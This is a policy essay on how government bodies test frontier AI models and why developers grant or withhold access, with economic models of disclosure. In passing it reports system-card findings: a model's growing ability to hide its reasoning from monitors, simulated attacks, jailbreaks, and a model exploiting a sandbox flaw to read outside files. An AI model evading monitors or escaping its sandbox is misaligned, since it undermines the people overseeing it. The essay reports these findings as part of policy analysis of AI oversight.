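The two sides could not simply pool what they knew. The NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. In its post on nuclear safeguards, Anthropic describes how they got round this:

1. The NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of signs that separate weapons development from nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it.
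2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that works in real time.
3. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated artificial test prompts from them, so that no real user's conversation was needed. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels.
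5. Anthropic refined the classifier and the two sides repeated the check.

In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. Every error was a missed weapons query, so the overall error rate of 3.8% must equal the miss rate of 5.2% multiplied by the share of concerning prompts. If there were just over 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of nearly 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

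That matters because almost all real conversations about nuclear topics are innocent. If ten out of 10,000 such conversations were concerning, a false-alarm rate of just 1% would produce about 100 false alarms, against nine or ten real catches. Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, where it wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic judged that the classifier worked well in practice but gave no accuracy figures for real conversations.

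This looks like real influence, because Anthropic built a safeguard from knowledge it could not lawfully have gathered alone. But Anthropic wanted the safeguard, so the case doesn't show what the NNSA could make an unwilling developer do. The NNSA's obvious threat would be to withhold the list from a company that refused to cooperate, but that would leave a popular model less able to spot someone seeking a nuclear weapon, which would hurt the government at least as much as the company. Anthropic also keeps what it has learned, and it planned to share its approach with other developers through an industry body. It would need the NNSA again mainly if the threat changed or new models made the old list inadequate.

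### Nuclear weapons, hacking and biology

Nuclear weapons best support the claim that governments have knowledge no company can buy. Governments did the research, and most of the knowledge a working design requires beyond basic physics is still secret. A company can hire a retired weapons designer, but the designer is not allowed to share those secrets.

The claim is weaker for hacking. Private security firms employ many skilled people, and the developers' own models now find flaws on a scale that few human teams could match. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes Mythos as able to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic responded by sharing a preview with 150 organisations and others in cyber defence. In one UK AISI test, a model attacks a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, which would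 take a skilled human about 20 hours. The test is demanding, but a good private firm could build one like it.

Companies now sometimes bring secrets to the government, even about codebreaking, the NSA's own speciality. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The NSA still knows much more than any company about which foreign states are attacking whom and which systems most need protection. That helps it judge how much a new hacking ability matters, even if a company is better placed to discover it.

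The value of classified knowledge is less clear in biology. Defence laboratories have studied how to turn pathogens into weapons and have good reasons to keep the results secret. But much of the underlying science is published, and universities and companies employ many biologists. The presence of the National Institutes of Health on the TRAINS Taskforce suggests that civilian expertise matters too. A lack of practical laboratory skill may also be a major obstacle for an attacker, and people learn that skill at the bench rather than from secret files. Classified knowledge is probably most useful for judging how much a model helps with the last steps towards a weapon, and much less useful for judging its help with ordinary laboratory work.

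### What secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot check a secret test. Under the June order, the NSA's director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that nobody outside has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. It proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. This would take extra time, and because the centres depend on defence contracts, they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Even so, adding a second group of cleared experts would be an improvement.

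Secrecy may also be spreading to work that used to be more open. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (26 June 2026) responds to reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because open findings help other researchers.

Even the developer may not learn what the testers found. Under the June order, agencies will share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained that a company can decline to hand over its model but cannot see or contest the benchmark that decides its label, Breaking Defense reported. Secrecy also makes repairs harder. An engineer who knows that a model gave a dangerous answer, but not which part was dangerous, may block too little or may block a whole subject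 that students and power-station staff need. The NNSA solved this with a list that uncleared staff could use, but work on the list began only after a year of red-teaming. A developer with a launch in two weeks needs something faster. Clearing a few of its engineers in advance would help, and the White House memorandum's offer to assist with vetting could be a step towards that.

A tester that depends on intelligence agencies may come to share their priorities. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to "all the models", to use as well as to test. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that, according to current and former officials, the NSA was already trying out Mythos to test the defences of American military networks. It was also evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese,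 Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Such an agency has conflicting interests in a model that is very good at hacking, because the ability that makes the model dangerous to release also makes it useful to spies. The new American benchmark also covers only hacking, while UK AISI's broader programme includes manipulation of people and the effects of AI on society, which intelligence agencies may have less reason to care about.

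### Which agency has the advantage

CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and found and exploited serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent, so VandeHei's claim that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models is too strong. But CAISI was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times, while tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters. CAISI can get classified knowledge from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. If those agencies deal with developers directly, as the NNSA did with Anthropic, developers need CAISI less as a go-between.

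UK AISI is in a similar position at home, because most of the secrets belong to GCHQ and the defence laboratory. It adds people who understand both the models and the threats, and who can turn a classified concern into a test. That is valuable, but it is closer to technical skill than to secret knowledge. American developers can get classified expertise on nuclear weapons from the NNSA and on foreign hackers from the NSA. British agencies surely know some things that the Americans don't, but the two countries share so much intelligence that the difference is probably small. Knowledge of weak points in British infrastructure helps the institute protect Britain, but it gives an American developer little reason to hand over a model.

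Access to Mythos offers a rough check on whether developers choose government testers for their classified knowledge. UK AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive the model for safety testing in April 2026, according to The New York Times. France did not get it, though it has nuclear weapons, intelligence services and its own AI institute. If Anthropic had wanted state secrets from a foreign tester, France should also have been a strong candidate. UK AISI's technical skill and existing relationship with the company better explain its access, but they did not guarantee access to later models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which could both still turn to American agencies for classified expertise.

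## The argument that developers cooperate for their reputation

A developer that doesn't need a government's expertise or secret information might still want to say that a government tested its model. Customers may find the product easier to trust, investors may worry less about a scandal, and legislators may decide that voluntary testing works well enough without a law.

If developers cooperate for their reputation, they need people to hear about the tests but gain little from thorough ones. They would also prefer a tester with an impressive name to a more skilled one that nobody has heard of. A developer that wants its bugs found, by contrast, will give testers plenty of time and has no special reason to tell the public.

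Some reviewers do give developers credit for outside scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists "strong external testing" among OpenAI's highlights and praises Anthropic's commitments to third-party audits. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with earlier ones, and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to judge how transparent and verifiable the cards are. But the readers of such comparisons are mostly specialists, and it is much less clear that a company choosing an AI supplier asks which government tested the model.

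Legislators are probably a more valuable audience. A licensing law could delay every launch, so a developer might accept a lot of testing to avoid such a law. In May 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked ministers how they were ensuring that companies develop AI responsibly. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026) records that the minister, Kanishka Narayan, began his answer with UK AISI. When Mohamed objected that voluntary commitments were not enough, Narayan cited existing rules on how people use AI, new powers over chatbots, and the institute again. He did not offer compulsory testing. The institute therefore helps ministers explain why they have not legislated, whether or not developers intended this when they agreed to cooperate.

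However, no developer can keep this benefit to itself. If three companies' cooperation persuades Parliament not to legislate, a fourth that refused also avoids the law. Because there are so few frontier developers, each might expect legislators to notice its refusal, but only if legislators can find out who refused.

### How system cards report government testing

A developer can most obviously claim credit for cooperating in its system card. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI named UK AISI as a tester of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and of how easily a monitor could follow its reasoning. Besides the simulated attacks, OpenAI included the institute's estimate that, without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve competition maths problems of about 31 minutes' difficulty half the time, compared with under four minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6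 Sol. Astra also followed instructions controlling its written reasoning in 93% of samples, against 48% for Sol. Both abilities could help a model hide its intentions from a monitor. More reassuringly, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

Four private organisations also looked for jailbreaks in Astra and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI didn't name them, but it did name the government body that made some of the worst findings in the card. A company that cared only about its image would probably have named the private organisations and left out the government body's name.

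OpenAI was more selective in its summary for the public. The *Safety overview* (2026), dated the same day, describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and admits that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. It does not mention UK AISI or the simulated attacks. About ten weeks earlier, the introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) said that the company had "previewed" the models' capabilities to the US government, which could mean either a test or a briefing.

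How Anthropic credits outside testers varies from model to model. Its card for Claude Opus 5 credits UK AISI with tests on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Its card for Mythos 5 names METR, a private evaluator, and describes METR's results as consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion about the model's research abilities. For Mythos 5.1, which UK AISI did not get to test before release, Anthropic reports that "a partner" saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment for the test, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Readers cannot tell from the word "partner" whether the tester was a government body, which matters for judging how independent the finding is.

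Google DeepMind (2025) named three private testers of Gemini 3, including Apollo Research, in a post announcing its expanded partnership with UK AISI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained on his site, thezvi, that Google had not named its external testers in the documents released with the model, so nobody could check whether they were reputable or included a government institute. He suggested that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts on the day of release.

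xAI has disclosed the least about who its testers are. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) credits unnamed "third-party evaluators" with testing an early version's policy on refusals. The company's card for Grok 4.5 draws on internal evaluations and public benchmarks, with results that xAI says come from the final version unless it states otherwise. That is a real advantage over testing an early version, but the company is marking its own work.

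| Model | Outside tester, as the developer describes it | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | UK AISI, by name | Simulated attacks, greater ability to evade monitors, no unprompted sabotage of safety research |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | UK AISI, by name | Tests on a cyber range |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | An unnamed partner | One low-severity escape from a sandbox |
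| Gemini 3 (Google DeepMind) | Three private testers, in a separate post | Extensive testing, without results in that post |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | Unnamed third-party evaluators | A test of refusals on an early version |

The developer publishes all of these documents, so it decides when they appear and what goes in the summary. UK AISI seems to have had some say over the passages on Astra, because they contain caveats that OpenAI had little reason to add, such as the statement that the institute "makes no claims about the overall monitorability of the model".

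The institute fully controls only what it publishes itself, which may come out after the developer's own account, as its post on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks did. Its report on the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The delay can affect what people learn at launch. The highest rate of simulated attacks in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra was 12%, and anyone deciding whether to buy the model at launch had only that figure. The day after the institute's post, the headline of Constantin (2026) gave a rate more than twice as high: *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. The two figures may come from different versions of the test, so OpenAI did not necessarily understate the rate.

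### Why silence should look bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a paper that helps explain why a company might volunteer for a test even if it expected a mediocre result. They considered sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. Buyers know that sellers can prove it, so they assume the worst about a seller who offers no proof.

Suppose customers would pay £90 million for access to a very safe model, £60 million for a fairly safe one and £30 million for an unsafe one, and they think a model is equally likely to be any of the three. Ash has a very safe model, Birch has a fairly safe one and Cedar has an unsafe one. A free test measures safety perfectly, and each developer can publish its result or keep it private.

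1. If nobody publishes, customers cannot tell the models apart and will pay the average, £60 million, for any of them.
2. Ash publishes its result, because customers will then pay £90 million.
3. Customers now know that a silent developer is not very safe. They will pay only £45 million for its model, the average of 60 and 30.
4. Birch therefore publishes too, and gets £60 million.
5. Only an unsafe developer would still be silent, so Cedar gets £30 million whether it publishes or not.

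Birch published its middling result voluntarily because customers would otherwise have confused it with Cedar. If real customers reasoned this way, UK AISI would not need legal power to get developers to submit their models.

A tester can also attract companies while revealing very little. In 1999 the economist Alessandro Lizzeri analysed a certifier that learns a product's quality and chooses how much to tell buyers. Suppose the tester in the example announces only who took part, and customers assume that any developer who refuses is unsafe. All three developers then take part, and customers pay the average of £60 million for each model. Ash would rather have its excellent result published, but it would get only £30 million by refusing.

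| What customers learn | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | £60m | £60m | £60m |
| Each result, or the developer's silence | £90m | £60m | £30m |
| Only who took part | £60m | £60m | £60m |

In the last case each developer would accept up to £30 million in costs to take part, although customers learn nothing about which model is safest. Lizzeri's certifier reveals little because that lets it charge high fees. UK AISI has no such motive, but its testing still takes up developers' staff time and exposes them to the risk of leaks. Lizzeri's model suggests that companies may be eager to take a test from which the public learns almost nothing. He also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal more, which is a reason to welcome private evaluators alongside the government's.

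### Why silence is safer in practice

Both arguments depend on customers knowing which developers could have taken a test and didn't, and the British government mostly refuses to tell them. In January 2026 an MP asked whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it tests or can access. He cited commercial and security sensitivities, and said the institute aims to publish results where possible.

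Suppose that, in the example, half of all developers have no result to publish, perhaps because the institute was busy or its findings are secret, and that customers cannot tell which half. If there are six developers, two of each kind, then one of each kind has a result. The very safe and fairly safe developers with results publish them. The other four stay silent, and their models are worth £90 million, £60 million, £30 million and £30 million, so customers will pay the average, £52.5 million, for a silent developer's model. If Cedar has a bad result, it now gains £22.5 million by hiding among the developers with nothing to publish.

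The government has sensible reasons for declining to comment. News of a test could reveal an upcoming launch, and a company might be slower to start talking if it expected ministers to announce every disagreement. But bad publicity is one of the few penalties available to a tester without legal powers, and UK AISI would have some leverage if it could announce that a developer had refused a test. The current policy leaves that publicity to journalists and their sources.

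Developers and their customers may also disagree about what counts as a good result, whereas everyone in the example wanted the same thing and the test measured it. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose builders had reviewed its security and planted no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs. A bank might see that as a warning about the model, while a firm that sells security testing might see it as a reason to buy. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't describe what an ordinary customer would get.

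UK AISI sets no score that a model must reach before it goes on sale, so a developer can truthfully say that the institute tested its model even if the findings were alarming. A careful reader of the system card would discover those findings, but someone who had only heard that the government tested the model might assume that the government had approved it.

### The charge of unearned credibility

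Critics argue that developers benefit from this confusion. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* gives the example of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released after UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in its safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. The public knew that government experts had examined the model, but those experts had not confirmed that the released version was safe. A developer can in this way gain credibility from a test of a product that it has since changed.

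The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds raised the charge in the House of Commons in May 2026, in the same session as Mohamed's question. She said that the institute's analysis before release "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images" and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that a number of those cases were illegal, that the government would enforce the law, and that it was still discussing further policy. He did not say whether UK AISI had tested the Grok models that made the images.

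The natural reply to Dodds is that UK AISI never certified those models, because it doesn't certify any. Most of its published work on safeguards concerns dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and testing whether a model will help make a pathogen doesn't show whether it will produce sexualised images. xAI also does not seem to have used the institute's name to improve its reputation, since it did not name the evaluators in its Grok 4.20 card.

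This reply defends the institute against the claim that it approved Grok, but it does not fully answer the critics. UK AISI has a team on criminal misuse, so the public could reasonably expect some of its work to cover illegal images. If an experienced MP suggests that the institute's testing might have stopped the images, other people probably overestimate it too. Narayan could not easily correct her, because telling the Commons that the institute had not tested a particular Grok model would have been the sort of running commentary that the government refuses to give.

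The exchange also suggests that testing is an unreliable way for developers to avoid regulation. Dodds argued for replacing voluntary tests by citing a failure that she believed had followed one. A developer that took part in the hope of looking responsible could therefore help make the case for a law.

### Who pays when a developer skips a test

Public criticism sometimes seems to work. In April 2025 Fortune (2025) criticised Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (a shorter document similar to a system card), despite promises it made at an international summit in Seoul. *Open Letter Background Information*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, gives a timeline of what followed. Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about UK AISI's involvement. A week later it published a card that did not mention external testing, and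 on 28 April it added a reference to unnamed "third party external testers". Google later said that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after releasing it. By the end of the year it had expanded its partnership with the institute and provided early access to Gemini 3.

xAI followed a similar course. Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025 that the company had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. By April 2026 it was publishing system cards, and in May it signed an agreement with CAISI.

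Google and xAI both moved in the direction their critics wanted, but the criticism may not have been the reason. Google also gained a research partner, and xAI may have wanted federal customers. Google's quickest response to criticism was to add a few words to a document, which is much easier than giving a government access to a model. Bad press may therefore be more likely to get companies to revise their documents than to submit their models for testing.

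Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 is a more direct case. Eight days later, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test the model but had given access to similar American organisations. It was the first Anthropic model that the institute had missed. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the story to an international audience. The headlines were awkward for a company that presents itself as unusually careful about safety.

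Even so, Anthropic's reputation probably suffered little. The story broke after the launch, and the only people who could use the model were approved partners in Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws, who had a strong reason to want a model that was good at hacking. Much of the coverage was also about governments, so a reader could easily have blamed the White House. Kelly described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers, and Ruberry described fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

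UK AISI probably lost more than Anthropic did when the public learned that it had missed an important model, because its reputation rests partly on seeing models that almost nobody else can. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays the Financial Times' account of concern inside both the institute and the government. If bad publicity hurts the tester more than the developer, the tester has little reason to threaten the developer with it.

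OpenAI did submit GPT-6 Astra to UK AISI, which led to a headline that month about simulated attacks. Someone who saw only the headlines might have concluded that OpenAI's model was the more dangerous of the two, when the main difference was that UK AISI had tested it. A developer that cared only about the next week's press would do better to skip any test it expected to go badly.

Refusing testing could do more harm to a developer's reputation over a longer period. If criminals used an untested model in a serious attack, journalists and legislators would quickly find out that its developer had refused government testing, and the company would look far worse than Anthropic did in September. That possibility gives developers a reason to submit the models they consider most dangerous. It evidently was not enough to make Anthropic submit Mythos 5.1, which the company considered too dangerous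 to offer to the general public.

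## The argument that access depends on company goodwill

Anthropic broke no law and faced no known penalty when it left UK AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1. Sceptics think the possibility of being left out has shaped the system from the start. The institute has skilled staff and a record of getting flaws repaired, but it can test only the models that companies choose to show it. If the sceptics are right, government testers can influence companies but have no means of putting pressure on them.

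The argument rests on how many decisions the developer makes. It chooses which model to submit, and it can change the model afterwards. In *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) warned that this left government testers open to a "bait-and-switch", because small changes to a product can undo the safety features they examined. The developer also decides how long testers have before launch, how much of the model they see, and whether to act on what they find. If it stops cooperating, the institute has no regulator or court to turn to.

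A company also has most reason to withhold a model when it expects a bad result, so the institute might see a reassuring selection that leaves out the worst models. That has not consistently happened, though in the case of Mythos, submission was still Anthropic's choice. Anthropic submitted the model while considering it too dangerous for the public, and the institute released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The New York Times.

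### Who holds this view

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, made this argument in May 2024 after speaking to dozens of people who work on AI testing or on safety in other industries. It compared AI with medicines, where a drug company may help to design the standards for a trial but a regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. It concluded that testing AI means little without a similar power. By July 2026 it described the testers' technical capacity as world-class, according to a summary in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It still objected that they relied on companies' cooperation and had no link to a regulator who could act on their findings.

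The Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard made a similar argument to ministers on 8 July 2026, complaining that Britain relied on "the good graces of the Americans" (Business and Trade Committee transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He overstated his case at first by claiming that UK AISI was testing none of the big companies' models, but his later examples were better. The institute could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5, and it had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was so short. In both cases the developers had granted access, but not enough for a full test.

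In November the same committee, since renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, agreed with much of this. It concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, the disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote the same month that frontier developers' goodwill was "no longer certain". Peers have raised the matter more cautiously. One asked in the House of Lords whether ministers would give the institute binding regulatory functions, and Baroness Lloyd answered in October 2025 that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

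Some researchers worry more broadly about whether Britain will be able to keep using the most advanced AI at all. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes a briefing for MPs on this question. Access for use is a different problem from access for testing, since a country could buy a model after its release without having tested it beforehand. But both depend on decisions by foreign companies and their governments.

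Most of this evidence concerns developers' freedom to refuse access, which nobody disputes. Predicting when they would refuse is harder, and the best guide is what they did after they first promised access.

### What developers promised and what they delivered

The promise dates from May 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he got each of them to agree to let British officials test new models before release. The following month he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access" for research and safety, while his staff were still trying to work out what that meant.

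The government first asked for the models' weights. The companies refused, because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments might have demanded the same. Relations became strained. Officials dropped the request after realising that they could run their planned tests by chatting with a model. According to TIME, they privately admitted that asking had been a mistake, and decided that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them.

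Officials worried that if the tests ran on a company's computers, its staff could watch them and adjust the model to pass, so the companies agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers kept classified information out of their prompts. They could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that can design experiments for the first can probably do so for the second. These terms gave the institute some protection, although it presumably had to trust the companies not to keep logs.

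Developers were slow to provide the access they had promised. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had all committed to early access by the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, relying on press reports, wrote that three of the four main developers had not given UK AISI the access it had requested to their latest models. The exception may have been Google, since TIME later revealed that UK AISI had tested Gemini Ultra before its launch. Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both kept their promise by June 2024. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was unclear whether it had shared any beforehand.

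By November 2024 UK AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hersey (2024) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that officials said companies had come forward because the institute was "world leading". The officials also said that the government's promised legislation would make it easier to work with more companies, which suggests that they did not expect the institute's expertise alone to persuade every company.

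No such law has been passed, but access has still widened. The number of models tested had roughly doubled by April 2026, according to a ministerial answer published by Parallel Parliament, though that count includes models already on sale. Better evidence of wider access includes the models without safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied in 2025, access to Mythos, and the partnership with Microsoft.

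The institute had no legal powers, so they cannot explain the improvement in access. It had become much more skilled over the same period, which supports the idea that companies cooperated to get its expertise. The threat of legislation might also have helped, since Labour promised before the 2024 election to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. But access kept widening while the promised law was not introduced, so the threat was probably not the main reason.

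The shortfall in early 2024 is evidence against relying on goodwill. Company heads had made a promise to a prime minister, who announced it publicly. Several then failed to keep it on time and faced no apparent consequences beyond some critical articles.

### A model of the bargain

A simple model helps to show why the same developer might welcome the testers one month and turn them away the next. The developer weighs six things:

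- V, the value of the test to the developer, mainly from faults found before customers or criminals find them.
- R, the gain to its reputation.
- P, the penalty it expects if it refuses.
- D, the cost of any delay to the launch.
- L, the expected cost of leaks, including theft of the model.
- A, the expected cost of adverse findings, such as bad publicity or pressure to restrict the product.

It grants access when

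V + R + P > D + L + A.

Expertise mainly raises V, because better testers find more faults that the developer wants to repair. Leverage in the strict sense is P, and it matters only when V and R fall short of the costs. Access then depends on whether P is large enough to make up the difference. When V and R already exceed the costs, the developer cooperates willingly.

Greater skill also has a downside for the developer, because a better tester probably finds more of the dangerous abilities that a company cannot simply fix. A therefore rises along with V. Deeper access also raises L, through the risks of theft and tampering that Hurel and colleagues describe.

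A developer that refuses access to UK AISI currently faces almost no penalty. The government could make access a condition of doing business in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people, but a developer might stay out of that market for a while rather than comply. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* studied 375 model releases and noted that companies have sometimes launched late in Britain and the EU, or not at all. The government would also have to be willing to shut out companies whose investment it wants.

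#### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a full test takes ten working days and delays the launch by the same amount. In a quiet season each day of delay costs the developer £0.4 million, so D is £4 million. The developer values the test at £12 million and the gain to its reputation at £3 million. It puts the expected cost of leaks at £2 million and of adverse findings at £5 million, and there is no penalty for refusing. The total benefit of £15 million exceeds the total cost of £11 million, so the developer grants access.

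Now suppose a competing model is about to launch. Customers who switch may not come back, so each day of delay costs £2 million and D rises to £20 million. The costs are now £27 million and the benefits are still £15 million, so the developer refuses, even though the testers are as skilled and as friendly with the company as before.

The developer might refuse the test even if the institute were more skilled. Suppose the institute became twice as good at finding everything, so that V rose to £24 million and A to £10 million. The benefits would be £27 million and the costs £32 million, so the developer would still refuse.

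However, the developer could also offer the testers two days instead of ten. They would find less, so V might fall to £6 million and A to £2 million. The delay would cost £4 million. The gain to reputation might not fall at all, because the developer could still name the institute in its system card.

| £ million | Full test, quiet season | Full test, rival about to launch | Two-day test, rival about to launch |
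|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Value of the test (V) | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Reputation (R) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for refusing (P) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay (D) | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Leaks (L) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Adverse findings (A) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Net gain from granting access | +4 | −12 | +1 |

The two-day test is the developer's best choice. So when competition is intense, developers may start by shortening tests rather than refusing them, and the public may not notice. This would fit the shortened testing window for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although a shortage of testers could have the same effect.

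The option of a short test also raises the penalty needed to secure a full one. A penalty P of more than £12 million would make the developer prefer a full test to an outright refusal. But a rule that merely required "access" would achieve little, because the developer would avoid the penalty by offering two days. The penalty would have to apply to inadequate access as well, and it would have to exceed £13 million, because the developer would be giving up the £1 million it gains from the short test.

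The example assumes that testing delays the launch. If the institute can test while the developer finishes its own checks, D may be close to zero. The simplest way to protect access is therefore to start testing early. But an early version may differ from the one customers get, which brings back the bait-and-switch problem.

### Why a developer might cooperate at a loss

The model so far leaves out future launches. The developer will have another AI system to test in a few months, and if it turns the institute away today, it may get less help then. This gives it a reason to cooperate even when a particular test is a nuisance.

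Suppose the developer in the example expects all its later launches to come in quiet seasons, when a full test is worth a net £4 million. Suppose also that the institute would never work with it again after a refusal, and would count a two-day test as a refusal. A full test now would cost the developer a net £12 million, which is £13 million worse than the two-day test. It should agree to the full test if it expects to want the institute's help with at least four more launches, because those are worth £16 million. If it expects only three, worth £12 million, it should offer the two-day test and lose the institute's help.

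The number of useful tests a developer can expect depends on how likely the relationship is to last. If there is an 80% chance each time that the institute's help will still be useful at the next launch, the developer can expect four more useful tests on average (0.8 divided by 0.2). At 60% it can expect only 1.5, worth £6 million, so it would not accept the full test.

This is a good reply to the claim that a tester without legal powers has no leverage. A developer that refuses a test today risks losing future tests that it values, so expertise can give the tester some leverage. That leverage lasts only as long as the developer wants the tests.

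The reply works best when launches are frequent, the tests are hard to replace, and urgent launches are rare. Frequent launches help less than they seem to, because the developer may always be racing a competitor. Less than three months separated GPT-6 Astra from its successor. At that pace, the developer has many future tests to lose, but it may never have a period when a full test would set it back little. If every launch matched the second column of the table, the developer would lose nothing by giving up full tests permanently.

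The threat to end the relationship also has to be believable, and UK AISI's probably isn't. Refusing to test the next model would hurt the government as much as the company, as would withholding the NNSA's nuclear list. The institute could more plausibly assign its best people to another developer's model or share less advice. If that spoiled one future test, the developer would lose only £4 million. The threat has no effect when someone other than the developer decides on access, as when the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold models from the institute.

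The institute risks more than the developer if relations break down, because it could lose specialists as well as access to the model. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that "we want to preserve our relationships with labs" and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. He also said that the institute would ask for model weights again, "more intensely", if it came to need them. But a tester in that position may well ask for less than it wants, or keep a complaint private. Repeated dealings can therefore keep both sides cooperating on terms that favour the company.

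Developers may have given wider access in 2025 and 2026 to protect a relationship they valued, or because each test had become more useful. No public case shows a developer accepting a test it would have preferred to skip.

### The government's defence of the voluntary system

The minister Kanishka Narayan gave the fullest defence at the July 2026 hearing. He argued that what matters is whether Britain can examine models and reduce their risks before release, and that a law is only one way to achieve this. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained early access by law. He said Britain was also the only country outside the United States with early access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. When Maynard asked whether that meant all their models or only some, Narayan replied that for recent models UK AISI had evaluated "all the core frontier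 models" from those companies.

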